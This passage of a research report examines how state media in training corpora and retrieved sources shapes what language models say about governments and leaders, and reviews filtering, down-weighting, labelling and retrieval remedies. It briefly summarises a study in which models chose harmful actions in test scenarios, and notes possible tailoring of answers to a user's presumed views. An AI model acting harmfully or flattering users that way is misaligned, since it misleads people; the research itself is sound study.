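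The comparison cannot isolate why R1 differs, because the two models also differ in training text, post-training and legal obligations. For the 37 countries, a company's own choices are a less likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have no evident reason to make their models more favorable to Turkmenistan's government, least of all only in Turkmen. They could still do so by accident if their filters for political questions work differently across languages.

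None of the team's robustness checks cover the possibility that a model adjusts its answer to the person who seems to be asking. Such adjustment cannot explain the Llama result, because the base model and the retrained ones received the same Chinese questions. It could contribute to the gap in commercial models. Simple flattery would make models praise Sweden in Swedish, which they don't, but a model might have learned that people writing in Turkmen expect respectful language about the president. It would have learned this from its training text, although not necessarily from state media.

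An auditor can test this by asking the model the same question about the president in Turkmen and in English, in each language once for a user who claims to live in Ashgabat and once for a user who claims to live in Berlin. If the Turkmen answers are warmer than the English ones wherever the user claims to live, the language matters more than the stated location. If the English answers become warmer when the user claims to live in Ashgabat, the stated location is affecting the model's answers.

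### Vaccine schedules and the pull of American text

The team's audit of vaccine advice is relevant to the same problem because its questions never named a country. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus at what age, in months, a child should receive a specific dose of a given vaccine. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries and compared the answers with 1,128 official recommendations, mostly from the World Health Organization's records. A parent asking in Croatian probably wants Croatia's schedule, but the language was the only indication of the country in the question.

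The most common answer in every language was the American schedule. Opus gave it 64.8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 68.8 per cent and GPT-4 77.8 per cent. These figures include cases where the local schedule matches the American one. Where the two differed, the models still gave the American age between 50.8 per cent (Opus) and 68.8 per cent (GPT-4) of the time.

For the 487 recommendations that differed from the American ones, the models gave the local age more often when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8 per cent of the time or so for a language with 60 per cent of its speakers in one country, and almost 17 per cent of the time for a language with 98 per cent. The result held when the team kept only one country per language, and when they looked only at doses in the first year of life. The models also sometimes named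 the country's health ministry as their source without being asked.

This supports the idea that a national institution has more influence on answers in a language that is mostly its own. But even at the highest estimate, GPT-4o gave the wrong age for the country about five times out of six. The analysis also leaves out the amount of text in each language. Japanese, Korean and Italian are highly exclusive and have a lot of web text, so some of the apparent effect of exclusivity could come from volume.

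The same two influences, English text and the local institution's text, may shape how models portray presidents. The vaccine results suggest that English text can have a strong influence even where an official body publishes a clear answer. But an age in months is a single fact that transfers easily between languages, while the tone of a political profile depends on the words a model has learned to use in the language it is written in. A model might therefore draw its facts about a president from English text and its tone from the state news agency. The vaccine audit cannot show whether this happens.

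### Repeating the experiment in a smaller language

The Llama experiment needs only one graphics processor, so a small team could repeat it in Turkmen or Khmer. The hardest choice would be the starting model. Llama 2 suited the Chinese test because it was trained on little Chinese text but could still write the language. In a smaller language, a model trained on very little text may not be able to write a coherent answer, and one that writes well has probably been trained on state media. Such a model would already be slanted, so adding more official text would appear to have little effect.

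Comparing the retrained models with one another avoids much of this problem, because they all start with the same slant. Four comparisons would cover most of the doubts about the Chinese experiment:

| One model receives | The other receives | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from the state news agency | Articles from a foreign broadcaster in the same language | The effect of who wrote the news |
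| Articles from the state news agency | Posts about politics by ordinary speakers | What official text adds to what people write |
| Web text with official articles at their real share | The same web text without those articles | The effect at a realistic dose |
| Official articles first, then other text | The same texts in the opposite order | The extra influence of text seen last |

Comparing models trained with and without a realistic amount of state media is easier in a small language than in Chinese. A team could train on all of FineWeb-2's Turkmen pages, about 238,000, in one run and leave out the government's pages in a second. If each page made one training example, the full set would take about 3,700 steps at the batch size the team used for Llama 2, less than four times as long as their run. Doing the same with 636 million Chinese pages would not be feasible on one processor.

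The questions also need to change, because most of the team's prompts were about institutions and the country as a whole. A study of how models portray a president needs enough questions about current office-holders, as an audit in Khmer would.

If the model trained on state agency text becomes more favourable to the president and the model trained on RFE/RL's text becomes less favourable, the source of the news is the likely cause. If both become equally favourable, the cause is probably something the two sets of text share, such as the polite forms that Turkmen writers use for any head of state.

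## Changing the source mix in training

If official news can make a model more favourable to a government, a developer can try to undo the effect by changing how much each source counts in training. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from other problems, such as stopping models from learning about biological weapons, so any estimate of how well the methods would work on portrayals of leaders is partly guesswork.

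### Deleting controlled outlets

Deletion is the simplest option. Before pretraining, a program compares each page's web address with a list of outlets and drops the matches.

The closest experiment is about AI rather than politics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about treacherous AI systems makes a model behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, changing only what the text said about AI. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful one of two actions in 45 per cent of the test scenarios. When they removed most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, the figure fell to 31 per cent, still more than two thirds of the original rate.

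The effect of filtering may also be easy to reverse. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models without any practice at answering a check to the king. After the practice was added, the most advanced of these models learned the skill with less than 1 per cent of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting a warm-up period. A company that retrains a filtered model on new local news might therefore quickly restore the official portrayal of a leader. The saving was much smaller for an arbitrary rule that did not fit the rest of chess, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn as the real rule. Nobody knows whether official slogans are more like the real rule or the arbitrary one.

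The loss of text from deletion is easiest to see in a small language. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages. A corpus of one million Uyghur pages with the same proportions would include about 178,000 from state media, 104,000 from controlled outlets and 74,000 from outlets with no label. Deleting the controlled outlets would leave 896,000 pages, a loss of 10.4 per cent. The developer could restore the volume by showing the model each remaining page 1.12 times on average. That is a modest amount of repetition, given that Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times to train a model for 34 European languages.

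Almost all of the deleted pages are news, though, and repetition can't replace them. The share of news lost depends on how many of the other 822,000 pages are news, which Li and colleagues did not measure. The table assumes that every state media page is news.

| Share of the other 822,000 pages that are news | News pages before deletion | News lost if controlled outlets go | News lost if all state media go |
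|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 194,000 | 53% | 92% |
| 10% | 260,000 | 40% | 68% |
| 25% | 384,000 | 27% | 46% |

On these assumptions, cutting a tenth of the language's text removes between a quarter and a half of its news, and may not change the balance of what remains. Because of the 2025 relabelling, the controlled Uyghur pages could include Radio Free Asia's as well as those of Chinese outlets. If each supplied half, the filter would delete 52,000 pages from the Chinese outlets and as many from Radio Free Asia, which contradicts them. The developer should check each outlet before deleting anything by label.

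Excluding state media from training data would remove useful text, even if the list of outlets were correct. State outlets publish flood warnings, exam dates, football results and the text of new laws. This writing is usually edited and uses standard spelling, and some languages have little other text of that quality.

Developers could delete only the pages that name leaders or political institutions, since official wording in the Chinese corpus was concentrated on those subjects. Even when pages are deleted, a model can often learn their facts from other text. Marosi and Antal also trained models with 7 billion parameters on web text that kept only 30 per cent of the passages stating a country's capital. The models fell behind by less than a 70 per cent cut would suggest, because they learned the capitals from the rest of the text too.

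Fluency is harder to replace. A model that learned the Uyghur words for courts, elections and protest only from official articles also learned the official way of using them, but without those articles it may not be able to discuss these subjects in Uyghur at all. Deleting all the official articles would probably do more harm than good for a language in that position.

### Official text outside the listed sites

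Filtering by domain also misses most of the text it is meant to remove. About 88 per cent of the Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated media came from outside known government and news sites. A developer who removed all of those sites would still leave some 2.7 million matching documents in the corpus.

The same deletion would remove 7.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, or roughly 14 million. Only about 380,000 of these share wording with the official articles. The other 97 per cent or so contain no official wording that Waight and colleagues' search could detect, although many could still be official in tone.

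In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected the pages that four search engines returned in January 2024 for queries in nine languages about 20 pro-Kremlin claims. Trained coders judged 2,183 pages and found that 18 per cent supported the claim in question. A blocklist merged from four public lists of propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carried the same claims.

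The alternative is to judge the text itself. Tonneau and colleagues scored several programs by F1, which combines the share of supporting pages a program finds with the share of its findings that are right; a perfect score is 1. The best language model scored 0.73, and classifiers trained for the task scored about 0.5. Smaller language models often flagged pages that only discussed a claim. A training filter that made this mistake would delete independent reporting on the subject, which the developer most needs to keep.

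Human coders also found the task hard. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about claims that require interpretation, such as whether Western media censor important information, and rarely about concrete ones.

Judging documents by their content can take little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A keyword search let 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents through without further review, and a small classifier read the rest, using an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation used to train the model. A filter for text about a president could use the names and nicknames of leaders and institutions as keywords, but its classifier would need examples labelled by people who read the language.

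Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde used a cruder method. They first deleted domains on blacklists of sites linked to Russian propaganda. When they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, they sorted the text statistically into 200 clusters by vocabulary. They then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

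This filter catches copies on unlisted sites, but it selects text by subject, not stance. An exiled newspaper's report on the war could end up in the same cluster as a state agency's, and the filter would then remove both. The team's main benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and school knowledge, so they cannot show whether the filter changed the political slant of the model's output.

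Most of the Chinese matches mix official passages with other material, and developers could filter such pages by token instead of by document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. It also worked despite errors in the labels when the model had enough pretraining. With this method, a developer could train on a district office's page but skip the paragraph copied from the party press.

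### Capping and down-weighting

A developer can reduce an outlet's influence without removing it. Capping keeps a fixed share of the outlet's pages, while down-weighting keeps every page but lets each one change the model's weights less. The two methods may have the same effect. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, training on a tenth of the examples of a skill gave the same result as training on all of them at a tenth of the usual strength.

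In the million-page Uyghur corpus, giving the 104,000 controlled pages a weight of 0.1 should have about the same effect as keeping 10,400 of them. Down-weighting pages instead of removing them preserves reports of events covered only once, such as a flood or an appointment.

The effect of a cap depends on what the rest of the corpus teaches. Marosi and Antal express this as

effective supervision = (*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*),

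where *f* is the share of the text kept and *τ* is how much the rest of the corpus teaches the same thing, as a multiple of what the capped text adds. A result of 1 means that the cap has no effect.

Suppose that a developer keeps a tenth of the pages on known official sites. If nothing else in the corpus repeats the official account, *τ* is 0 and 0.10 of the original influence remains. If copies on other sites influence the model as much as the official sites do, *τ* is 1 and 0.55 remains. In the Chinese corpus, 88 per cent of the matching documents are on other sites. If every matching document influenced the model equally, *τ* would be about 7 and 0.89 would remain.

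The formula predicted the chess results closely without adjustment, but it was less accurate for most other skills until the researchers fitted it to each one. Nobody has tested it on political tone.

Capping a source has a smaller effect than deleting it, and the gap widens as a model improves. Over the same period of training, the shortfall in log-odds grew by 0.22 for chess models whose training data included 30 per cent of the examples and by 1.39 for models whose data included none.

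A strict cap on official text removes much of the training data where there are few alternatives. If 10,000 Uyghur pages named Xi Jinping and 9,000 of them were official, the developer would have to discard 8,000 pages, or 80 per cent of the text on the subject, to bring the official share down to half. The model would then have to learn about Xi mostly from text in other languages.

### Removing near-copies

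Models learn repeated phrases best, so removing duplicate text from training data should weaken official slogans without anyone deciding which outlets the state controls. Most developers remove duplicates anyway.

But the usual deduplication programs look for pages that are largely the same, and official text more often spreads as passages within other pages. Bergmanis and colleagues used a tool that marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word runs have appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs are. In the earlier text-matching example, the factory's sentence about staff welfare shares five of its 11 runs (45 per cent) with the state agency's, so the tool would keep it.

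Lowering the threshold would catch more official text, but it would also catch legal notices, quotations and independent articles that cite a speech at length. Processing order also matters, because the tool treats the second copy as the duplicate. If the state agency's pages go first, the tool could remove a newspaper article that reprinted a statement and added two critical paragraphs. Processing independent outlets first would avoid this.

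Removing repeated crawls of the same page is no better a remedy. Li and colleagues report that FineWeb's developers found models performed worse when their training text was deduplicated across all snapshots rather than within each one. Removing repeats would also change little in small languages, since it removes only about 2 million of the 39 million non-English state media pages.

### Telling the model who is speaking

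With labelling, the developer keeps every document and puts its source, such as the web domain, in front of it, so that the model can learn which kinds of text come from which sources. In principle, a model trained this way could treat praise for a president as typical of his government's news agency rather than of writing in general.

Labels help models learn. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that full domain names worked much better than the endings of addresses alone, and suggests that labels work by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained ones helped.

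These results suggest labelling state media pages with the outlet's web address rather than as "controlled" or "independent", a two-way split that is probably too coarse. The address also avoids disputes over which label an outlet deserves, because it records only where the page came from, such as Xinhua's site.

However, all three studies measured how quickly models learn to do well on general tests, not whether they treat sources differently. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It trained models on synthetic documents that asserted invented facts, and varied how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared. This had no strong effect on whether the models adopted the claims. A model could therefore learn that a passage is typical of a state agency and still repeat it as fact.

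Labelling can also make a model worse at handling short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial grammars and found that those trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. The gap closed with longer prompts. A user's question about a president is usually short and has no source label. Labelling by domain, like deleting by domain, would also miss official text repeated on other sites, such as a factory's page.

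### Adding other accounts

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text worked much better than removing it. They kept the AI discussion in the corpus and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The rate of harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when they filtered out the AI discussion instead. On questions the added documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Combining the two methods worked no better than adding documents alone.

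Part of the effect remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added text made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

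One per cent of the million-page Uyghur corpus is only 10,000 pages. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each test question, so at that density 10,000 pages would cover three or four questions. They could generate as many documents as they liked because their aim was to instil a behaviour. A developer who generated thousands of critical articles about a president would be producing propaganda, so the added text has to be real reporting.

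That text can come from several places, each with its own difficulty:

- **Broadcasters abroad and exile outlets.** These are the best source where they exist, but some block crawlers, so the developer may need a licence.
- **Archives.** Closed newsrooms and older crawls can supply reporting up to the closure. They can't cover what happened afterwards.
- **Translated reporting.** It fills gaps fastest but brings in a foreign newsroom's choice of subjects, and errors of translation with it.

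There is also some evidence against relying on translation. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) briefly continued pretraining two models on parallel text (the same content in several languages). This slightly helped the mostly English model recall facts across languages but harmed the multilingual one.

The developer could also repeat scarce independent reporting in training. In TildeOpen's data, repetition increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. If the Uyghur corpus had 20,000 independent news pages, showing each one 2.5 times would give them the weight of 50,000 pages, but it wouldn't add information about events those pages don't cover.

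### Correcting the answers afterwards

A developer can also change the model's behaviour in post-training without changing the corpus. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for treating left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. A judge model compares each answer with prewritten left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and scores it for bias and helpfulness. The method multiplies the two scores, so an evasive answer gets no reward even if it is balanced. The trained model was more consistent than every leading model the researchers tested.

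To use this for a president, the developer would replace the left-leaning and right-leaning answers with the government's account and its critics'. That works for questions of judgement, such as whether an economic reform was wise, but works badly for questions of fact, because an answer halfway between a documented arrest and the government's denial of it is wrong.

Another idea is to train the model to give the same answer in every language. Suppose a judge rates a model's portrait of a leader at 3 out of 10 for warmth in English and 8 in Uyghur. Training could move both answers to 3, 8 or something in between, and a paired-language audit would give a score near 50 per cent each time. If both moved to 8, the official portrait would have spread to English. DeepSeek V4 Pro already looks fairly even-handed in such an audit because its English answers also favour the Chinese government.

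Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close the gap between languages by extensive fine-tuning, or by translating each question before the model answers it. They regard this gap as only "a visible symptom" of institutional influence. If a company translated Uyghur questions into English, users would get the portrayal found in English text. That might be more accurate, but it would discard whatever the model had learned from independent Uyghur writing. The official text would remain in the training data, and the developer would lose the easiest way to notice it.

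Agreement on facts is a safer aim, but it is hard to achieve. Von Rad and colleagues compared several post-training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but another method improved consistency the most. That method's gains did not carry over when the models wrote freely, as a chatbot does when asked about a leader.

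After any such correction, the developer should score the model's answers in each language separately against a list of facts compiled without using the model. It should also test requests that post-training is less likely to have covered, such as school essays.

### Who decides which sources count less

Deleting, capping and adding sources all require someone to judge which outlets should count for less or more. State Media Monitor changed its labels for some outlets within a year, and its classification of the American broadcasters is still unsettled. Tilde's blacklists target the kind of sites that Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council, a public regulator, has restricted. Latvia has strong reasons to fear Russian propaganda, but a filter based on such decisions still lets one government's agency influence what a model learns about another government.

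Commercial and academic ratings also have limits. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to study how models that process images and text judge the credibility of news brands. In its ethics statement, the paper describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. The study covers eight outlets, mostly in English, so it is little help in assessing Khmer or Uyghur newsrooms.

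Removing state media from training data risks replacing one official framing with another. If a developer deletes the Chinese outlets from the Uyghur corpus and keeps Radio Free Asia, that American-funded broadcaster could become the model's main source of news in Uyghur. Its reports on detentions may be accurate, but its choice of subjects would reflect its mission, and the model would learn little from it about ordinary life in Xinjiang.

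A partial solution is to reduce an outlet's weight only on pages about the government that controls it. Xinhua's articles about China's leaders would count for less, but its football reports would keep their normal weight. Voice of America would likewise count for less on Washington but not on Turkmenistan. Li and colleagues' dataset already records each outlet's country, and a list of names could identify the subject of each page. The rule would miss bias towards allies, such as the Chinese-language answers that are kinder to Russia, and bias against rivals. Detecting these would require a separate check of the articles.

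Few developers have published a policy on state media in training data. Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde describe theirs in one paragraph and don't list every blocked domain. The standard filters used to build CulturaX and FineWeb-2, two of the corpora Tilde used, don't take into account who owns a site. These filters are also unlikely to correct a political slant by accident, since Ceron and colleagues found similar political leanings in the English corpora they compared, which were built in different ways.

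OpenAI keeps the details of its training data secret, as Waight and colleagues note, so outsiders can't tell whether Xinhua's pages get full weight, reduced weight or none in training. A company could disclose this without releasing its corpus. For each language, it could publish the share of news text that comes from its ten largest sources and list the sources it has removed, capped or repeated.

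## Retrieving sources when the model answers

The documents a model retrieves before it answers are easier to control than its training text, which is fixed once training ends. A newsroom or library that builds an assistant on another company's model can decide which sources the assistant searches and remove a bad one the same day.

### From a question to a cited answer

A system with retrieval turns the user's question into one or more search queries, usually in the language of the question. A search engine or the developer's own index ranks pages by how well they match each query. Many indexes do this with embeddings, which here represent whole passages as lists of numbers, and put the passages closest to the question first. The system copies the top few passages into the model's input along with the question. The model then answers from those passages and what it learned in training, often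 with links.

Retrieving sources can fix several of the problems described so far. The model can use a page that reports an appointment made the day before, readers can follow the link to the source, and the operator can correct a mistake without retraining the model. When NPR, the American public radio network, sent Microsoft a list of questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions.

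Retrieval searches the same skewed web that the training text came from. Ranking by similarity favours pages that share the user's vocabulary, so a question phrased in official terms tends to bring back official pages. In Gazzetta's audit of answers about Iran, most answers that followed the state's account were to questions that used the state's wording.

An index that keeps every copy of an article can fill all its top results with one communiqué. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 state media articles that the crawler had saved more than once and found that 59 per cent of the copies were identical, while the rest differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout. They therefore recommend using only the latest version of each page for retrieval.

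Official pages can easily crowd out the others. If 80 per cent of the pages naming a president in some language are official, and a system reads five of them at random, the chance that all five are official is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 per cent. If 90 per cent are official, the chance is 59 per cent, and reading ten pages only lowers it to 35 per cent. Real search engines don't choose at random, but there is no particular reason to expect a ranking that ignores who wrote a page to find unofficial pages more often.

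*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how often seven AI systems cite news outlets with the outlets' shares of web traffic. Overall, the systems did not favour state-controlled outlets. But when questions were in a country's national language and only citations of that country's own outlets were counted (2,961 across 16 countries), state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times their share of traffic, while commercial outlets of similar size received 0.61 times theirs.

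The systems cited state outlets about as often as expected from their audience, and commercial outlets much less often than expected. Paywalls and blocked crawlers are a likely reason. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations of a country's outlets when the question was in the national language, and 6.0 per cent when it was in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets.

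The language of the question may matter less when it isn't the state outlets' home language. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested chatbots in five languages and found that language had only a limited effect on how often they cited Russian state sources.

### Territorial disputes answered from state media

Citations show which sources a system read, but not how they affected its answer. Li and colleagues tested this effect with BorderLines, a set of 720 queries about 251 disputed territories. For Crimea, a model gets the same question in Russian, Ukrainian and English and must choose which country the territory belongs to.

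The researchers ran four models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia passages, and with state media passages. The state media passages came from either each country's English-language articles, which are mostly for foreign readers, or articles in its own languages. The researchers also varied whose articles a model could read. A question in Russian retrieved articles either from Russian outlets alone or from the pooled outlets of every country that claims the disputed territory. The single-country version imitates a language in which one government supplies most of the news.

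Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised the models' agreement with the reference answers in seven of eight settings (four models, each with two ways of choosing articles) and left it unchanged in the eighth. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in eight of 16 settings, left it unchanged in six and raised it in two.

The comparison favors Wikipedia because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia, so a model that retrieves it gets text close to the answers it is scored against. The drops in score with state media are more informative, though they show movement away from Wikipedia's view of a dispute, which one of the claimants may reject. The measure covers only answers in English.

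The differences between languages grew most when models retrieved English-language articles from a single country. Li and colleagues compared how often a model agreed with the reference when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory and when asked in the other claimants' languages. For Llama 3.1 8B and Command R, one rate was more than double the other. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners may be more partisan, that models may adopt a position more readily from English text, or both. Translating the domestic articles into English and repeating the test would help to separate these explanations.

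Pooling all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent across languages for every model and every type of source. It also produced the lowest agreement with the reference, especially when the articles were in the countries' own languages. A model that retrieves two governments' accounts may give the same answer in every language, but the pooled articles don't show which account is right.

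Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and left newer models to later work. Their questions were about territorial disputes, not leaders. Choosing a country's name is much simpler than describing a president. At least two governments publish on a territorial dispute, but perhaps only one publishes on a president's own record.

### When one side has written nearly everything

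Search engines had trouble with data voids long before chatbots did. A void can occur because a subject is obscure or because journalists can't report on it. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, points out that a void can also occur when the reporting is scattered across languages. A system that searches in only one language may then find little, even though there are good reports in others.

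Some researchers think that Russia deliberately creates or exploits these voids by publishing huge numbers of articles for AI systems to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found little evidence that this was why chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites, and suggested that the cause could be gaps in credible information. Riddle, a site about Russian politics, reports that the study put each prompt to each chatbot four times, on separate computers in Manchester and Bern, and that the chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere.

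That was a small study of chatbots with web search, and it doesn't rule out an effect through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group DFRLab, found articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and from RT in Common Crawl, and in some cases got a large open model to reproduce such text almost word for word. In countries with few independent outlets, a lone state news agency fills the gap in coverage of leaders, whatever its motive.

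The share of chatbot answers on news topics that contained false information rose from 18 to 35 per cent in NewsGuard's yearly tests when chatbots stopped declining questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The chatbots also gained web search over the same period, so the tests can't separate the effects of the two changes. Claude's rate stayed the same, while Gemini's rose from 7 to 17 per cent.

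### Two tests that seem to disagree

Two tests of how chatbots handle foreign governments' claims had very different results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, the chatbots rebutted false claims about three quarters of the time. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers.

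| | NPR and NewsGuard | Global Disinformation Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, each with a fact-check by NewsGuard | Claims on Kremlin-aligned sites with little or no mainstream coverage |
| Systems | Six chatbots popular in the US, all with web access | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search |
| Answers | 30 questions per chatbot, in English | 128 scored answers per model |
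| What the headline figure counts | Answers that rebut the claim | Answers that repeat the claim, including those that go on to question it |

Much of the gap comes from the last row. The Global Disinformation Index also reports how each model treated the claims it repeated. Recalculating those figures as shares of all 128 answers gives a different result.

| Answer | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
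|---|---|---|
| Does not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeats it, with a specific caveat or contradiction | 42% | 14% |
| Repeats it and attributes it, without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presents it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude avoided or questioned the claim in 72 per cent of its answers, close to NPR's figure of three quarters. Mistral did so in only 43 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because NPR counted an answer as a rebuttal only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Some of the answers in the second row would have failed that test.

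The choice of claims probably explains much of the rest. NPR used recent stories that had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to investigate. One falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot corrected a question that assumed Ukraine was responsible. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects on which a search would find little to contradict the claim. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

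Both samples are small. NPR's 180 chatbot answers cover only 15 stories. In the other study, Mistral answered one question, about whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. If the researchers repeated every question that often, their 128 answers per model came from only 16 questions.

The Volnoye example also shows how hard it is to judge truth in a data void. The Global Disinformation Index says mainstream outlets didn't cover the capture because it never happened. That may be right, but a true event in a remote village could also go unreported. Anyone who treated missing coverage as disproof would mistake a real arrest in Turkmenistan for an invented story if only one exile outlet had reported it.

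The test on data voids is closer to the real situation for portrayals of leaders. But both tests check only for false claims, so a chatbot would pass both if it summarised a month of accurate reports about cabinet meetings and never mentioned a jailed opponent.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. Chatbots were less likely than pages of ordinary search results to leave a false claim entirely unchallenged, while AI summaries at the top of search results were more likely to do so. Google's summaries rebutted most of the claims and Bing's failed to rebut most of them, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, so the results may not reflect its typical performance. They are still relevant here because questions about the president of a small country are also rare.

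### Asking for banned outlets by name

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with links and quotations, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots supplied the summaries even after reading web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

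Meta AI's refusals show that a company can block the outlets, but it is less clear that it should, because a journalist or researcher may have good reason to ask what RT is reporting. The test also shows only what chatbots will fetch on request, not how often RT shapes the answer to an ordinary question. The EU aimed these sanctions at Russian outlets, so complying with them would not stop chatbots from retrieving a Cambodian or Turkmen state agency's reports.

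A study by the British think tank Demos came closer to ordinary use. Researchers asked five models questions in English, German and French, based on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded the group, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52 per cent of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way, while 16.6 per cent endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions.

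OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model available only to developers. The other models included small ones such as Mistral Small 3.2. The models' failure to identify the source is probably the most useful finding for other countries, because a government anywhere can set up an organisation with a neutral name, and a model that relies on a page's own description of its source will treat that organisation as neutral.

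### Choosing and ranking the sources

Searching in several languages is the most obvious remedy. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only rebuttal of some false stories, which was in Turkish, and explained it in English. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues suggests that chatbots won't do this reliably by default, because multilingual retrieval systems tend to favour evidence in the language of the question or in languages with a lot of text.

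Searching in English as well does not guarantee an independent account. In the FineWeb corpora, Cambodian state outlets have about 1.09 million pages in English and 82,000 in all other languages combined. The English figure includes many repeated crawls, but even a quarter of it would be more than three times the figure for the other languages. Translating a Khmer question into English could therefore retrieve the same government's material for foreign readers, the kind that had the strongest effect in the territorial experiment. Searches should add the languages in which exiles, neighbouring countries' newspapers and foreign broadcasters write about the country.

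Ranking retrieved sources by reliability can help. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes adding two sets of the company's data to a commercial model. One set tracks false claims, and the model received NewsGuard's rebuttal when a question or an answer matched one of them. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, this model repeated none, while the ten leading chatbots repeated them 20 per cent of the time.

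NewsGuard sells the data and tested the system on the kind of claim its analysts track. A model that receives the rebuttal along with the question should do well on such claims. The method can't help with claims that nobody has checked, as is usual for claims about a minister in a country that few fact-checkers cover. Ratings of outlets have the same limit in small languages.

There is some evidence that the choice of sources affects the answers. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to rebut a claim than when it succeeded. But a chatbot also has fewer good sources to use when a claim has no good rebuttal, so the state-aligned sources may reflect a hard question rather than cause the failure.

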